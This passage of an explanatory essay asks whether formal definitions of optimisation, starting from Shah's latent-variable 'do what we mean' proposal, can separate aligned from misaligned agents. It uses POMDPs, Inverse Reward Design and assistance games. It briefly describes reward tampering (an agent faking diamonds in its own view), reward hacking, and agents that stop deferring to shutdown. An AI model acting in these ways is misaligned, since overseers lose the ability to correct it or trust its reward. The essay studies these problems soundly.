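# Can a formal definition of optimisation separate aligned from misaligned agents?

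## What does it mean for an agent to optimise something it cannot see?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. One branch, agent foundations, looks for exact definitions of everyday words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimise". Researchers hope, in part, that with a good enough definition they could inspect a system and tell whether it works for its users or for some other end. Many attempts start from a model that engineers and mathematicians developed long before alignment research began. In this model, an agent acts in a world it can only partly see and receives a numerical reward for what it does.

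Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, receives an observation from the environment, and updates its internal state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its internal state into an action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In this literature, optimising means searching for that maximum.

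Some goals cannot be expressed as maximising expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet to be expressed this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals under which some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other or measured on a common scale. The formal definitions that use rewards have the same restriction.

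The simplest version of the model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent may not know what an action will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

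Real machines can rarely observe the full state of their environment. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so it may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but unsure which floor it is on. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding two items to the four that define a Markov decision process. The right-hand column of the table applies the definition to a small problem in which an agent faces two doors, only one of which is safe, and can listen before opening either.

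| Symbol | Meaning | Two-door problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | left door safe; right door safe |
| A | actions open to the agent | listen; open left; open right; leave |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | listening changes nothing; opening or leaving ends the problem |
| R(s, a) | reward for action a in state s | −1 to listen; +10 for the safe door; −100 for the other; 0 to leave |
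| Ω | possible observations | a signal for left; a signal for right |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | listening gives the correct signal with probability 0.85 |

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* also lists a probability distribution over starting states. In the two-door problem, this distribution gives each door an even chance of being the safe one.

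The state of a POMDP is called a hidden state because the agent does not observe it directly. It is a type of latent variable, which is any quantity in a model that is not observed and can at most be inferred. The agent can learn about the hidden state only through the function O, called the observation model. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two small examples. In one, a sensor reports the correct one of two states 80% of the time, so the agent is better informed but still unsure. In the other, the sensor gives the same reading in both states, so the agent learns nothing about the state however often it looks.

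Reacting to the latest observation is not enough. Spaan repeats an example with two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, a different action moves the agent to the other state. Moving gives a reward of r, and staying gives −r. An agent without memory that always takes the same action moves at most once and then receives −r on every step. Choosing at random averages zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and after at most one bad step it receives r every time.

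Remembering everything would work too, but the record grows without limit. The standard remedy, which Spaan traces to papers by Stratonovich, Dynkin and Åström from the 1960s, is to compress the past into a belief state b, a probability for each hidden state. ("Belief" is a term of art here and implies nothing about a mind.) After action a and observation o, the agent computes its new belief by Bayes' rule:

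b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to one. If the agent has the model and a correctly computed belief, knowing the full history would not help it do better. A policy for a POMDP can therefore map beliefs to actions.

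What the agent maximises has to change as well. It would like to choose the action with the highest R(s, a), but it does not know s. It can only average over the states it might be in, which gives the reward of an action under a belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that if the transition and observation models are correct, the belief gives the true probability of each state, and ρ is the reward the agent will receive on average. This reply depends on the models being correct. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, distinguish agents with consistent beliefs from agents with correct ones. An agent with the wrong model can apply Bayes' rule correctly, take the best action given its beliefs, and still do badly.

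### The two-door problem

The two-door problem comes from Kaelbling and colleagues, who put a tiger behind one door and a large reward behind the other. In their version, the problem restarts each time the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed behind a random door, and the agent can never leave. A shorter variant removes the restart, lets the agent leave, and allows it to listen at most twice. The payoffs and the 85% listening accuracy are unchanged.

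At the start, the agent assigns each door a 0.5 probability of being safe. Opening either one has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so leaving, which is worth 0, is better. Suppose the agent instead listens and gets a signal that the left door is safe. This signal has probability 0.85 if the left door is safe and 0.15 if it is not. Since both doors were equally likely to be safe beforehand, the agent's belief that the left door is safe rises to 0.85.

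A belief of 0.85 is still too low to make opening the left door worthwhile, because the expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The loss is ten times the gain, so opening the door breaks even only when the agent's belief p satisfies 10p = 100(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.909.

A second signal pointing left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.970, and the value of opening to about 6.68. If the second signal points right instead, the two signals cancel, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the agent should leave.

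We can find the best plan by working backwards. After one signal, the next will agree with it with probability 0.745, so listening again is worth 0.745 × 6.68 − 1, or about 3.975, compared with 0 for leaving and −6.5 for opening. Subtracting 1 for the first round of listening makes the whole plan worth 2.975, which is better than leaving at once. The optimal policy is therefore to listen twice, open the indicated door if the signals agree, and leave if they do not.

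The agent nets 8 in 72.25% of runs and loses 2 in 25.5%. In the remaining 2.25%, it hears two false signals, opens the wrong door and ends on −102. Its average is 2.975. An agent that could see through the doors would collect 10 every time. No policy can recover the difference of 7.025, because it arises from the agent's inability to see the state.

The plan's true value also depends on whether the agent's observation model is accurate. If listening is only 65% accurate but the agent's model still assumes 85%, the agent will follow the same plan and compute the same value of 2.975. Its true average will be 4.225 − 12.25 − 2, or about −10. In Kaelbling and colleagues' repeating version of the problem, an agent that knows its hearing is only 65% accurate waits until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other, while an agent with 85% accuracy waits for a difference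 of two.

### What "the objective" refers to

The agent at the doors could reasonably be said to optimise any of three things. The first is the reward function, the list of payoffs fixed before the agent acts. The second is the reward received, which is 8, −2 or −102 depending on the run. The third is the feature of the world that the reward depends on, here the safety of the door the agent opens. Only this feature is hidden when the agent has to choose, since the payoffs are part of its model and the reward arrives afterwards.

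The distinction hardly matters in a problem this small, since the feature and the action fix the reward, but it matters a great deal once a machine computes the reward from sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, with the task of bringing diamonds and no rocks to a goal area. In one variant, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's four-tile field of view, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. The agent gets the maximum reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area. It can do this without changing the reward function or moving any real diamonds.

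One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues examine and credit to Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about where the diamonds are instead of from the picture. An agent that knows it has taped over its own lens has no reason to believe the extra diamonds exist. The remedy works only if the reward function reads the belief state correctly and the observations at some point reveal whether the task is getting done.

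The specified objective, which is what the designer wrote down, can also differ from the intended objective, which is what the designer or user wanted it to express. Suppose the designer of the two-door problem types the penalty as −1 instead of −100. The optimal policy under the mistyped payoffs is to listen once and open whichever door the signal favours, for an expected payoff of 7.35. Under the intended payoffs, that policy has an expected payoff of −7.5, and the agent meets the tiger in 15% of runs instead of 2.25%. The agent has made no error of inference or planning. More accurate hearing would help it, but better planning would not correct the mistyped penalty.

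Everitt and colleagues write the reward as R(s; θ), where the reward parameter θ fixes which of several reward functions applies. The value of θ that the designer writes down may differ from the one the designer intends. An agent can treat θ as unknown rather than take the written value as final, starting from a probability distribution over its possible values and using what it observes to narrow them down. The reward parameter is then a latent variable too, and the agent can hold beliefs about it just as it can about a door.

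Correcting the specification does not guarantee the right behaviour either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that a trained system may come to pursue an undesired goal even when the specification it learned from was correct. The objective specified for training is therefore distinct from the goal the system learns.

### What "aligned" means

None of this yet describes an agent that is on somebody's side. The usual reference for that is Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano's example is an assistant who thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get whatever H wants and bought apples only because it had a false belief about what that was.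 Correcting the belief would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

Aligned agents can therefore misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects and misjudge when to stop and ask. An agent that opens the wrong door on H's behalf after two false signals also still counts as aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment", and "aligned" has that sense from here on.

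Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, and both of its verbs are hard to pin down. "What H wants" requires an account of human wants that a machine could use, and supplying one is part of the alignment problem. "Trying" is hard to apply to software. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to say that a system tries to achieve whatever its training optimised it for, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not in general aim at it. The agent with the mistyped penalty raises the same difficulty. It pursues the typed payoffs perfectly, but the mathematics does not determine whether that counts as trying to do what its designer wants.

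The theory of POMDPs defines optimising exactly but has no notion of being on someone's side. Christiano's definition of alignment includes that notion but doesn't say exactly what optimising is. In *Do what we mean vs. do what we say*, Rohin Shah (2018) suggested one way to combine them, by asking whether a system optimises a latent variable or an explicit specification. Can a definition based on this distinction, or any other formal definition of optimisation, separate aligned agents from misaligned ones?

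## How was the line between doing what we mean and doing what we say first drawn?

Shah posted his suggestion on the forum LessWrong on 30 August 2018. The post is a few paragraphs long, and he noted at the top that he had written it quickly after a meeting at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Shah did his PhD there, on AI systems that learn to help a user without knowing at first what the user wants, and later joined a safety team at DeepMind. Warren Teitelman had already used the phrase "Do What I Mean" in the 1960s, as the name of a Lisp tool that guessed at corrections for programmers' typing errors.

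Shah started from a familiar worry, expecting a catastrophe if we wrote down an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and had a superintelligent AI optimise it. Even if the AI understood people perfectly well, the written function would still determine what it did. The agent with the mistyped penalty at the two doors has the same fault on a small scale.

His definition followed from this. He wrote that "the thing that is being optimized is a latent variable" in a "do what we mean" system, whereas it "is explicitly specified" in a "do what we say" system. He offered this as a potential definition and asked for disagreement.

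Shah added that "latent" only requires the thing being optimised to be hidden information, which need not involve a probability distribution. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme that Christiano proposed. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, which lets them handle harder questions than they could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the same answers by itself. They then repeat both steps with the new model as the helper. Nobody writes down an objective at any stage. Whatever the system optimises is implicit in how the person answers, and no later step makes it fully certain, so Shah would class the scheme as do-what-we-mean.

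This broad reading makes the definition harder to apply to some systems. In a POMDP, the hidden state is part of the model, with a symbol and a probability. Iterated distillation and amplification has no such symbol, so somebody has to look at the person's behaviour and judge what it is aimed at before the definition can apply.

### A written reward as evidence

Shah's main example, a method introduced in *Inverse Reward Design*, is much more exact. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target over what she expects to be grass and dirt. She writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of and didn't penalise, so a robot that maximises her reward drives straight into it.

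Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that training environment, as judged by the true reward. They compare this kind of interpretation to how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". Similarly, the robot interprets a reward function by considering what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else.

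In the model, a route ξ earns a reward of θᵀφ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists the features of the route, such as the number of grass tiles it crosses, and the reward parameter θ gives each feature a weight. The true parameter is θ\*. Alice writes down θ̃, which may differ from it, while thinking of a training environment M̃. The probability that she writes θ̃ is

P(θ̃ | θ\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[θ\*ᵀφ(ξ)] )

where the average E runs over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it pursued θ̃. In other words, imagine a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment, and score its behaviour by the true reward. The higher the score, the more likely Alice was to write that reward. The number β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best one available.

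This formula is an observation model, with the written reward in place of the signal at the two doors. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate θ:

P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp( β θᵀφ̃ ) / Z(θ)

P(θ) is the prior probability of the candidate, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes that θ̃ produces in training. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(θ) stops the robot from favouring a candidate merely because that candidate gives every route a high score.

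An invented example illustrates the formula. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over six tiles of dirt or over four tiles, two of which are grass. Every tile subtracts 1 from a route's value. If Alice minds grass, each grass tile subtracts another 4. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she minds it. If she does, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. If she doesn't, the dirt route is still worth −6, but the grass route is worth −4. Alice can write only two rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.998 if she minds grass and 0.119 if she doesn't. The robot's probability that she minds grass therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.89, or to 0.98 with β = 2.

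The same calculation leaves the robot's belief about lava at its prior. The training map has no lava, so each route on it earns the same reward whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful, and Alice was equally likely to write what she wrote in all three cases. The method can therefore identify which parts of the written reward carry information.

To do this, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know the written reward, the set of rewards that the designer was choosing from, and how an agent would behave under each of them. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because every term in Z(θ) requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One estimates Z from a random sample of rewards. The other works out how a robot would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if a human expert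 had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from these imaginary demonstrations. The second shortcut makes it clear that the written reward is interpreted only as a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the observation model to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward, so a feature missing from one environment can show up in another.

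### What the robot does with its uncertainty

The robot can still drive through lava even if it has a probability distribution over rewards. Suppose that on a new map it can take a route of four tiles, one of them lava, or a detour over six tiles of dirt. It thinks lava is equally likely to carry an extra reward of −10, 0 or +10, which averages to zero. At −1 per tile, the short route has an expected value of −4 and the detour −6, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point in their appendix that maximising expected reward under uncertainty about the reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty.

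They have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples reward parameters from its distribution, finds each route's lowest reward across those samples, and chooses the route for which that reward is highest. In the example, the short route's lowest reward is −14, so the robot takes the detour.

The worst case can apply to the whole route at once or to each step separately. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because it needs only one parameter in the sample that assigns lava a low reward, while the whole-route version needs a single parameter that does so for every kind of tile.

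Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the numbers that describe a tile happen to be zero for one option, that option is worth zero under every reward parameter. The planner will then prefer it to any alternative that even one sampled parameter scores below zero, though the zero only reflects how someone happened to encode the features. The remedy is to compare each option with a reference point, such as staying put or the average behaviour from training. The training average did best of the reference points tested, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, still lists several ways of computing a risk-averse policy, so the original method had not settled which to use.

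Both robots in the lava example optimise a hidden reward parameter, one on average and one in the worst case. Shah's definition puts them in the same class, although only one avoids the lava.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested Inverse Reward Design in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target tiles. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared robots that used Inverse Reward Design with robots that took the written reward literally, measuring the fraction of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

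Two of the four set-ups were deliberately easy. In one, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but no evidence about how much weight lava should carry. In the other, which modelled reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure), the robot had two sensors that agreed everywhere in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava tiles as the target and the other read them as grass. Alice's reward would have produced the same training behaviour with its weight on either sensor, so the robot could not tell which one she meant to rely on. It planned for the worst case and went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

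In the two harder set-ups, the robot had no lava indicator. It observed each tile as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The simulated designer did not account for lava and valued target tiles at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each tile as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on the label.

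The robots that used Inverse Reward Design touched lava less often than the literal ones, and with raw numbers the result was essentially the same as in the easy set-ups. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because a classifier that has never seen lava must still give it some label, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava tile as a target.

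The Lavaland results show only that the inference and the planning work together when the assumptions hold. The robot knew exactly which map the designer had in mind. The researchers, rather than real designers, supplied the written rewards, drawing them at random in the easy set-ups and fixing them in the hard ones. They also chose their planning method after comparing the options on the features from the two easy set-ups. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it to future studies with human subjects to test how well the assumptions describe real designers. Their formula treats a designer's mistakes as independent of one another, and they planned to try models that allow for systematic bias.

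They also admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things; their example is a giant pot of gold. If the strange tile on the short route had been worth +10, the cautious robot would still have taken the detour and ended up 12 points worse off. They thought the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by going back to ask the designer.

### Shah's reservation

Shah did not think that a system should only do what we mean. Inverse Reward Design considers a set of possible reward functions. If the true one is outside that set, perhaps because it depends on a feature the robot doesn't represent, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because it only redistributes probability among the candidates it starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise concede that if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, probably no linear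 reward would come close to the true one.

A later result in Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), supports the concern. The thesis studies a robot that may disobey a person's orders when it infers that the person wants something else. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, there is always some probability that the robot will act against the person's interests, no matter how long it learns.

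Shah's proposed remedy was to combine the two kinds of system. A do-what-we-mean core would usually do good things, and a do-what-we-say layer on top would add safety. The AI would shut down when people told it to, even if the core were completely sure what they wanted, and knew that they were making a mistake. Without the layer, an agent that has already learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, a problem known as fully updated deference. Shah thought his design resembled what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute means by "corrigibility", roughly a system's openness to correction and shutdown. He thought Christiano's use of the word was closer to doing what we mean.

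Shah wanted a safe machine to have something from each side of the line he drew in 2018, so that line did not quite separate good systems from bad ones.

### The first replies

A commenter, Dagon, objected that for very general, long-term preferences, doing what we mean may not be enough. People don't know what they want, so what they mean is poor evidence of it. Dagon thought "what I would want to mean" comes closer, but that it is hard to say which imagined, wiser version of a person still counts as that person. Charlie Steiner agreed that humans don't really have utility functions. An AI might learn how people would like to be interpreted as having one, then how they would like that interpretation to be interpreted, and so on without end, which he found neither practical nor desirable.

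Shah's answer was that we should ask an AI to optimise long-term preferences only if we keep a way to say "stop, I changed my mind". Someone who asks a machine to protect nature means that it should take sensible steps now, do nothing drastic that conflicts with their other concerns, and defer to them if they change their mind. A good do-what-we-mean system would take all of this into account. Shah conceded that his definition doesn't guarantee any of it, and claimed only that a system with a latent, uncertain objective could behave this way. That is a large concession, because this behaviour is what made such systems attractive.

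The commenter avturchin raised a different problem. Suppose he values apples and oranges equally and asks his robot for an apple. A robot that looked past his words to his values might bring half of each, ignoring his choice. This example is weaker than it seems, because a robot that treats the request as evidence has good reason to bring the apple. But avturchin added that choosing changes what a person wants, so the robot would have to decide whether to serve the preferences from before the choice or after it. Inverse Reward Design cannot represent such a change, because it assumes one true reward that stays fixed while the robot learns about it.

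In another exchange, about the shutdown layer, one participant treated an order to stop as evidence, because people might have data on how often a given method of learning values goes wrong, and the machine should take that into account. The reply was that an ideally corrigible AI should protect people even if they had given it the wrong method for working out what to value, and even if the AI knew everything. An order to stop would tell such an AI nothing new. It would only express people's objection, and they would have to hope they had built the AI to heed it.

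### Shah changes his mind

Some two years later Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, commented that he liked the post even more than when it came out, and that it now reminded him of Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020), an essay about facts that an AI may represent internally but that people can't easily extract or check. Shah replied that he now liked the post less. His reply came after Christiano's essay and probably before the middle of 2021.

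He had become less optimistic about definitions based on what "optimizing" is going on. Such definitions seemed to him too vague and too full of edge cases to be useful for alignment. He still thought this one could help people build formal models to analyse, as researchers had already done with assistance games and the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a human turn it off.

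He also called the definition flawed, because optimising a latent variable happens in any POMDP. He wrote that what the agent optimises depends entirely on how the latent variable connects to the agent's observations. He recommended three principles from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as a better version. They tie the machine's hidden objective to human preferences and treat human behaviour as the evidence for those preferences.

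Shah gave each of these points only a sentence or two, and some are more serious than others. A definition with unclear boundaries can still sort the clear cases, but if every agent in a POMDP optimises a latent variable, this definition doesn't distinguish between those agents.

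## Why does nearly every agent with partial information fit that definition?

Shah objected that optimising a latent variable is "true of any POMDP". An invented example shows why. Suppose a designer builds an agent to maximise the number of apples in a sealed box, and fully specifies the objective, so that a world with n apples in the box scores n. The agent can send apples down a chute and read a scale under the box. But apples vary in weight and the chute sometimes jams, so the agent never knows n. It can only keep a belief about n and choose the actions that raise the expected value of n. The agent therefore optimises a latent variable that is also explicitly specified, although Shah had offered those two descriptions as the marks of opposite kinds of system.

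*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post that extends the POMDP framework, describes another such agent, the paperclip maximiser, which is the stock example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal at everyone's expense. Its utility function counts the paperclips in the environment, but it sees only a computer screen of 1080 by 1920 pixels, which occasionally shows information about the rest of the world, such as the news. The number of paperclips is hidden from it, so on a literal reading of Shah's definition it does what we mean.

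Such an agent may never find out how well it is doing. If the designer takes away the scale, the apple agent can never tell whether the chute works or is blocked. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when reward depends on a hidden state, an agent cannot in general learn to do well, even in environments without traps. Without the scale, the apple agent would still have a best policy given its initial beliefs, and it would still be optimising a latent variable.

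"Any POMDP" is a slight overstatement. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also covers agents whose utility depends on their observations or their actions, such as a video-game player that values seeing a high score, or a "twitch-bot" that values only twitching. Neither agent is optimising anything hidden. The agent that covers its own view with fake diamonds is also an exception, because its reward depends on what it sees. Shah's definition would keep that agent out of the do-what-we-mean class, but it would still include the paperclip maximiser, so these exceptions don't help the definition.

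### Making the reward function uncertain

Perhaps we could repair the definition by requiring a do-what-we-mean system to be uncertain about its reward function. This would include Alice's robot in Inverse Reward Design, which doesn't know how much she minds grass. It would exclude the paperclip maximiser and the apple agent, which is unsure about the world but knows exactly what counts as success.

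The definition fits so many agents because anyone can move the boundary between the reward function and the world. If an agent with reward R(s, a; θ) knows neither the world state s nor the reward parameter θ, we can rewrite its problem by making θ a component of the state that never changes. The table shows both versions.

| | Uncertain reward | Enlarged state |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | the state s, and separately θ | the state x = (s, θ) |
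| Transitions | T(s, a, s′), with θ constant | T̃(x, a, x′) = T(s, a, s′) if θ′ = θ, otherwise 0 |
| Reward | R(s, a; θ), unknown because θ is unknown | R̃(x, a) = R(s, a; θ), a known and fixed function of x |
| Observations | O(s′, a, o; θ) | Õ(x′, a, o) = O(s′, a, o; θ′) |
| Starting belief | b(s, θ) | b(x), the same numbers |

With an uncertain reward, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′, θ) = O(s′, a, o; θ) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s, θ) / Pr(o | a, b)

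and with the enlarged state it gives

b′(x′) = Õ(x′, a, o) · Σₓ T̃(x, a, x′) b(x) / Pr(o | a, b)

The second sum runs over every pair of s and θ, but T̃ is zero wherever θ changes. Only the terms with the same θ remain, and they are the terms of the first sum. The two agents therefore hold the same beliefs after the same history. They also expect the same reward from each action, because

Σ_θ Σₛ b(s, θ) R(s, a; θ) = Σₓ b(x) R̃(x, a)

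Both sides are sums of the same products. Since the beliefs, predicted observations and expected rewards match, every policy has the same expected total reward in both versions, so a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. The agent on the left, with an uncertain reward function, is therefore the same agent as the one on the right, with a known reward function.

After reading Alice's written reward, her robot put the probability that she minds grass at 0.89. In the version with an uncertain reward, the robot is unsure whether the penalty for a grass tile is 1 or 5. In the version with an enlarged state, there is a single fixed rule: every tile has a penalty of 1, and a grass tile has an extra penalty of 4 in any world where Alice minds grass. In both versions the expected penalty for a grass tile is about 4.6, so the robot will cross four tiles of dirt to avoid one of grass,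 but not five.

The technique is standard. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses it for an agent that doesn't know how its actions change the world, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes unknown reward probabilities among the parameters that researchers can treat as unobservable states. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) applies the technique to a machine that helps a user whose goal it can't see, treating the goal as an unobserved part of the state that stays constant while the user works.

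Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function and only the human knows its parameter θ. They prove that a single-agent POMDP with only one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ can reproduce the results of any pair of human and robot policies. They also write that the robot should always have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", although an assistance-game robot is about as clear a case of a latent objective as the field has.

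An example from the same paper shows that the distinction can make little difference to behaviour. A human makes two items, paperclips or staples, while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a larger batch alone. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. In one version, the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If the robot started with every value of θ equally likely, then after seeing two staples it believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It will get no more evidence, so its best policy is to act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. A robot whose designer had set θ to 1/6 would do the same.

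We can also redescribe uncertainty about the world as uncertainty about the reward function. We would normally say that the two-door problem has known rewards and an uncertain world. But we can remove the safe door's position from the state and call it θ. The agent is then unsure which of two reward functions applies. One gives 10 for the left door and −100 for the right, and the other gives the reverse. The agent behaves as before, but it now has an uncertain reward function and so passes the repaired test.

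Fern and colleagues go further and conclude that any POMDP can be encoded as a problem of assisting a user with a hidden goal. The user in their proof hardly resembles a real user. It secretly picks one clause of a logical formula, then flips coins to set some of the formula's variables. The assistant sets the others and earns a reward if the secret clause comes out true. Their proof concerns how hard such problems are to solve, so this match is looser than the one between the table's two columns. They call the resulting problems "quite pathological", because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

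Someone might still want to keep θ separate for two reasons, the first of which is computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a planner solving the POMDP built from an assistance game has to consider every rule by which the human might turn a reward parameter into an action. With five human actions and four possible recipes in a cooking task, there are 5⁴ = 625 such rules, which the planner must combine with each of the robot's own actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, so nobody could list the rules. How the problem is written therefore matters to an engineer because it affects how fast the machine finds its policy, but it doesn't change whom the policy serves.

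The other reason is stronger. The equivalence holds for agents that maximise expected reward, and the cautious robot in Lavaland did not. If an agent is cautious about θ but averages over everything else, its behaviour can change when its designer moves a variable into or out of θ, so the boundary matters for such an agent. However, the boundary marks caution, and a misaligned agent can be cautious too, just as a thief who fears prison can plan for the worst case.

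### Three agents with the same numbers

Relabelling the two-door problem shows how much the mathematics leaves out. The invented versions below keep the same payoffs, even starting odds and 85% accuracy for each signal.

| | Door-opener | Assistant | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | which door is safe | which of two folders the user wants deleted | which of two stories the victim will believe |
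| Pay 1 for a signal | listen | ask the user a question | ask the victim a question |
| Act | open left or right | delete one folder or the other | tell one story or the other |
| +10 | the door is safe | the user wanted that folder gone | the victim pays |
| −100 | a tiger is behind it | the user needed that folder | the victim calls the police |
| 0 | leave | decline the task | hang up |

The door-opener's problem involves no human, the assistant is working out what somebody meant, and the fraudster is working out how to rob somebody. All three have the same optimal policy, with the same average of 2.975.

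Renaming the entries in the assistant's list of states, actions, transitions, rewards and observations turns it into the fraudster's. Any test that takes such a list and returns "aligned" or "not aligned" without using the entries' names must therefore return the same answer for both. This is true whatever the test measures, including whether the agent optimises a latent variable, whether its reward is uncertain, how much reward it would give up for information, and how close it comes to the best possible score. It is true even if we know for certain which POMDP a given machine is solving, which is hard to determine.

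A definition has to classify fraudsters and assistants correctly even when their numbers are the same. In practice the two may usually face different odds, so an investigator could use the numbers as a hint.

A more promising objection is that the list is too short because it omits the victim's losses. A model that included the victim as a second player, with her own payoffs, would show that the fraudster gains what she loses. This is correct, but the richer model separates the two agents by describing how the machine's reward relates to a particular person's. Facts about optimisation alone don't determine that relation, so the objection abandons the original idea.

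Christiano's definition already treats alignment as a relation between a machine and somebody, since it calls a system aligned *with* an operator. Suppose a criminal runs the fraudster as a piece of software. The software is trying to do what the criminal wants, so it is aligned with him but not with the person it defrauds. We therefore can't tell whether a machine is aligned from a description that doesn't mention anyone it could be aligned with.

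The relabelling is close to published models. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) discuss a "doorman" problem in which a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, and a machine that can't see the destination opens doors ahead of them. The machine is helping the person, and the problem is again a POMDP with one hidden component. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an assistant that estimates a person's cognitive state and mental limits from their behaviour, then chooses which past observation to remind them of. A fraudster needs an accurate estimate of what someone currently believes just as much as a good assistant does.

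### Latent to whom?

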